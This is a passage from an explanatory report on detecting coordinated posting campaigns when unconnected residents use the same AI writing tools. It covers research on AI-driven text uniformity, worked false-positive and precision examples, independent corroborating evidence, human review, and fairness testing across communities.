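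Computer code shows the opposite pattern. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 entries to programming contests on the site Kaggle. After AI assistants arrived, contestants' code became more similar in its literal text but not in its approach to the problem. One example is the seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. By May 2026, 92% of entries that set a seed used 42. Programmers already liked this number as a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, and AI assistants seem to have spread it. Burtch suggests that people still choose the parts they care about and leave the rest to the model, which makes the same choices for everyone.

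Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 texts and also found that AI made the writing more uniform without changing its core content, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). The conflict with Dolezal and colleagues over style may come from differences in the kinds of text or the measures used, and none of these studies settles it.

If Burtch is right, the change is a problem for campaign detection. A resident might tell a chatbot exactly why she supports the congestion charge and let it choose the post's opening and the order of her points. Qiu and colleagues found that stock openings and other recurring features of form were the best evidence that two texts came from one model. Posts by unconnected residents who use that model would share those features.

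Everything beyond these measurements is projection. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of authors' native languages had weakened in research abstracts since language models arrived, and weakened much more when one model rewrote every abstract. The paper treats the rewriting result as an upper bound, because real authors use AI selectively. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) suggests that widespread use of writing assistants may gradually narrow the range of styles people use. The simulation in which Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a model write the background posts is also a warning about a possible future.

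Suppose again that two posts match 1 time in 100 if they come from the same campaign and 1 time in 10,000 otherwise. In a rough worst case, 250 of 1,000 residents ask the same chatbot for a post supporting the charge, and their posts match each other as often as the campaign's do. Those 250 posts would produce about 311 matching pairs, compared with 199 from the operator's 200 posts. The analyst would find two suspicious groups, and the larger one would consist entirely of innocent people. The actual number of matches among residents should be lower, because they would use different chatbots and give them different details.

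### Acting on a cluster

Unusually similar posts are a good reason to investigate, but imposing a penalty requires more evidence. Garland argues that universities should never use a detector's score as the only evidence of misconduct, and the same rule makes sense for similarity.

A second piece of evidence can greatly increase precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to campaigns. Of the 3,797 accounts that the detector flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, 800 belonged to campaigns. If investigators checked the flagged accounts for a shared login device and found one for 90% of the campaign accounts and 1% of the organic ones, 720 campaign accounts and 30 organic ones would remain. Precision would rise from 21% to 96%. At a false-positive rate of 16.6%, the same check would raise precision only to 30%, so investigators would need more evidence.

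This works only if the second clue is independent of the first. Posting within the same hour would add little, because residents who answered the same email would share both wording and timing. Account creation dates are better, unless the group's email also prompted many members to open accounts.

People should review the evidence before a platform suspends anyone, but rereading the posts won't help much. Readers in the study by Dawkins and colleagues were right about only 54% of the hardest posts. Reviewers need information that the detector didn't have, such as login records, and enough time to consider innocent explanations. At five minutes per account, one person would need about eight working weeks to review 3,797 accounts, and nearly seven years to review the 166,634 flagged at the higher rate.

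Before using a detector at all, a platform should measure how often it wrongly flags different communities, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend. Garland proposes a procedure for universities that would transfer fairly well:

1. Collect texts known to be human-written from each group of students, such as native and non-native speakers.
2. Run the detector on each group's texts and record its false-positive rate.
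3. Report that rate alongside the share of AI text the detector catches.
4. Repeat the test for each type of assignment.

For campaign detection, the platform would need sets of posts by unconnected people from the same community, because a single human-written post isn't enough to measure how similar that community's posts are. These sets should include difficult cases, such as activists who share talking points. They also have to be large, because even if a detector wrongly flagged none of 300 accounts from a community, its true error rate there could be as high as 1%.

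Garland would let universities set different cutoffs for different groups. That is riskier on social media, where an operator could have its accounts pose as members of the community with the most lenient cutoff. A platform might do better to keep one cutoff and require stronger outside evidence before acting against accounts in communities where errors are common.

When messages carry real names, an agency can ask the people named whether they sent them. This tests consent directly and gives no advantage to people who write without AI. It works best at the time of submission, for instance through a confirmation link, because few people may reply months later, as in the California case. Silence shouldn't count as a denial. Confirmation protects people whose names are used without permission, but it does little against invented residents, because an operator can also create an email address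 for them and click the link.

The response can also be milder than removing an account or throwing out a comment. An agency can read the argument in 10,000 matching letters once and record the number of signatures without knowing who organised them. A platform could keep a suspicious cluster out of its list of trending topics while it checks the accounts. If the cluster turned out to be the residents' group, its members would have lost some publicity for a few days but kept their accounts and posts.
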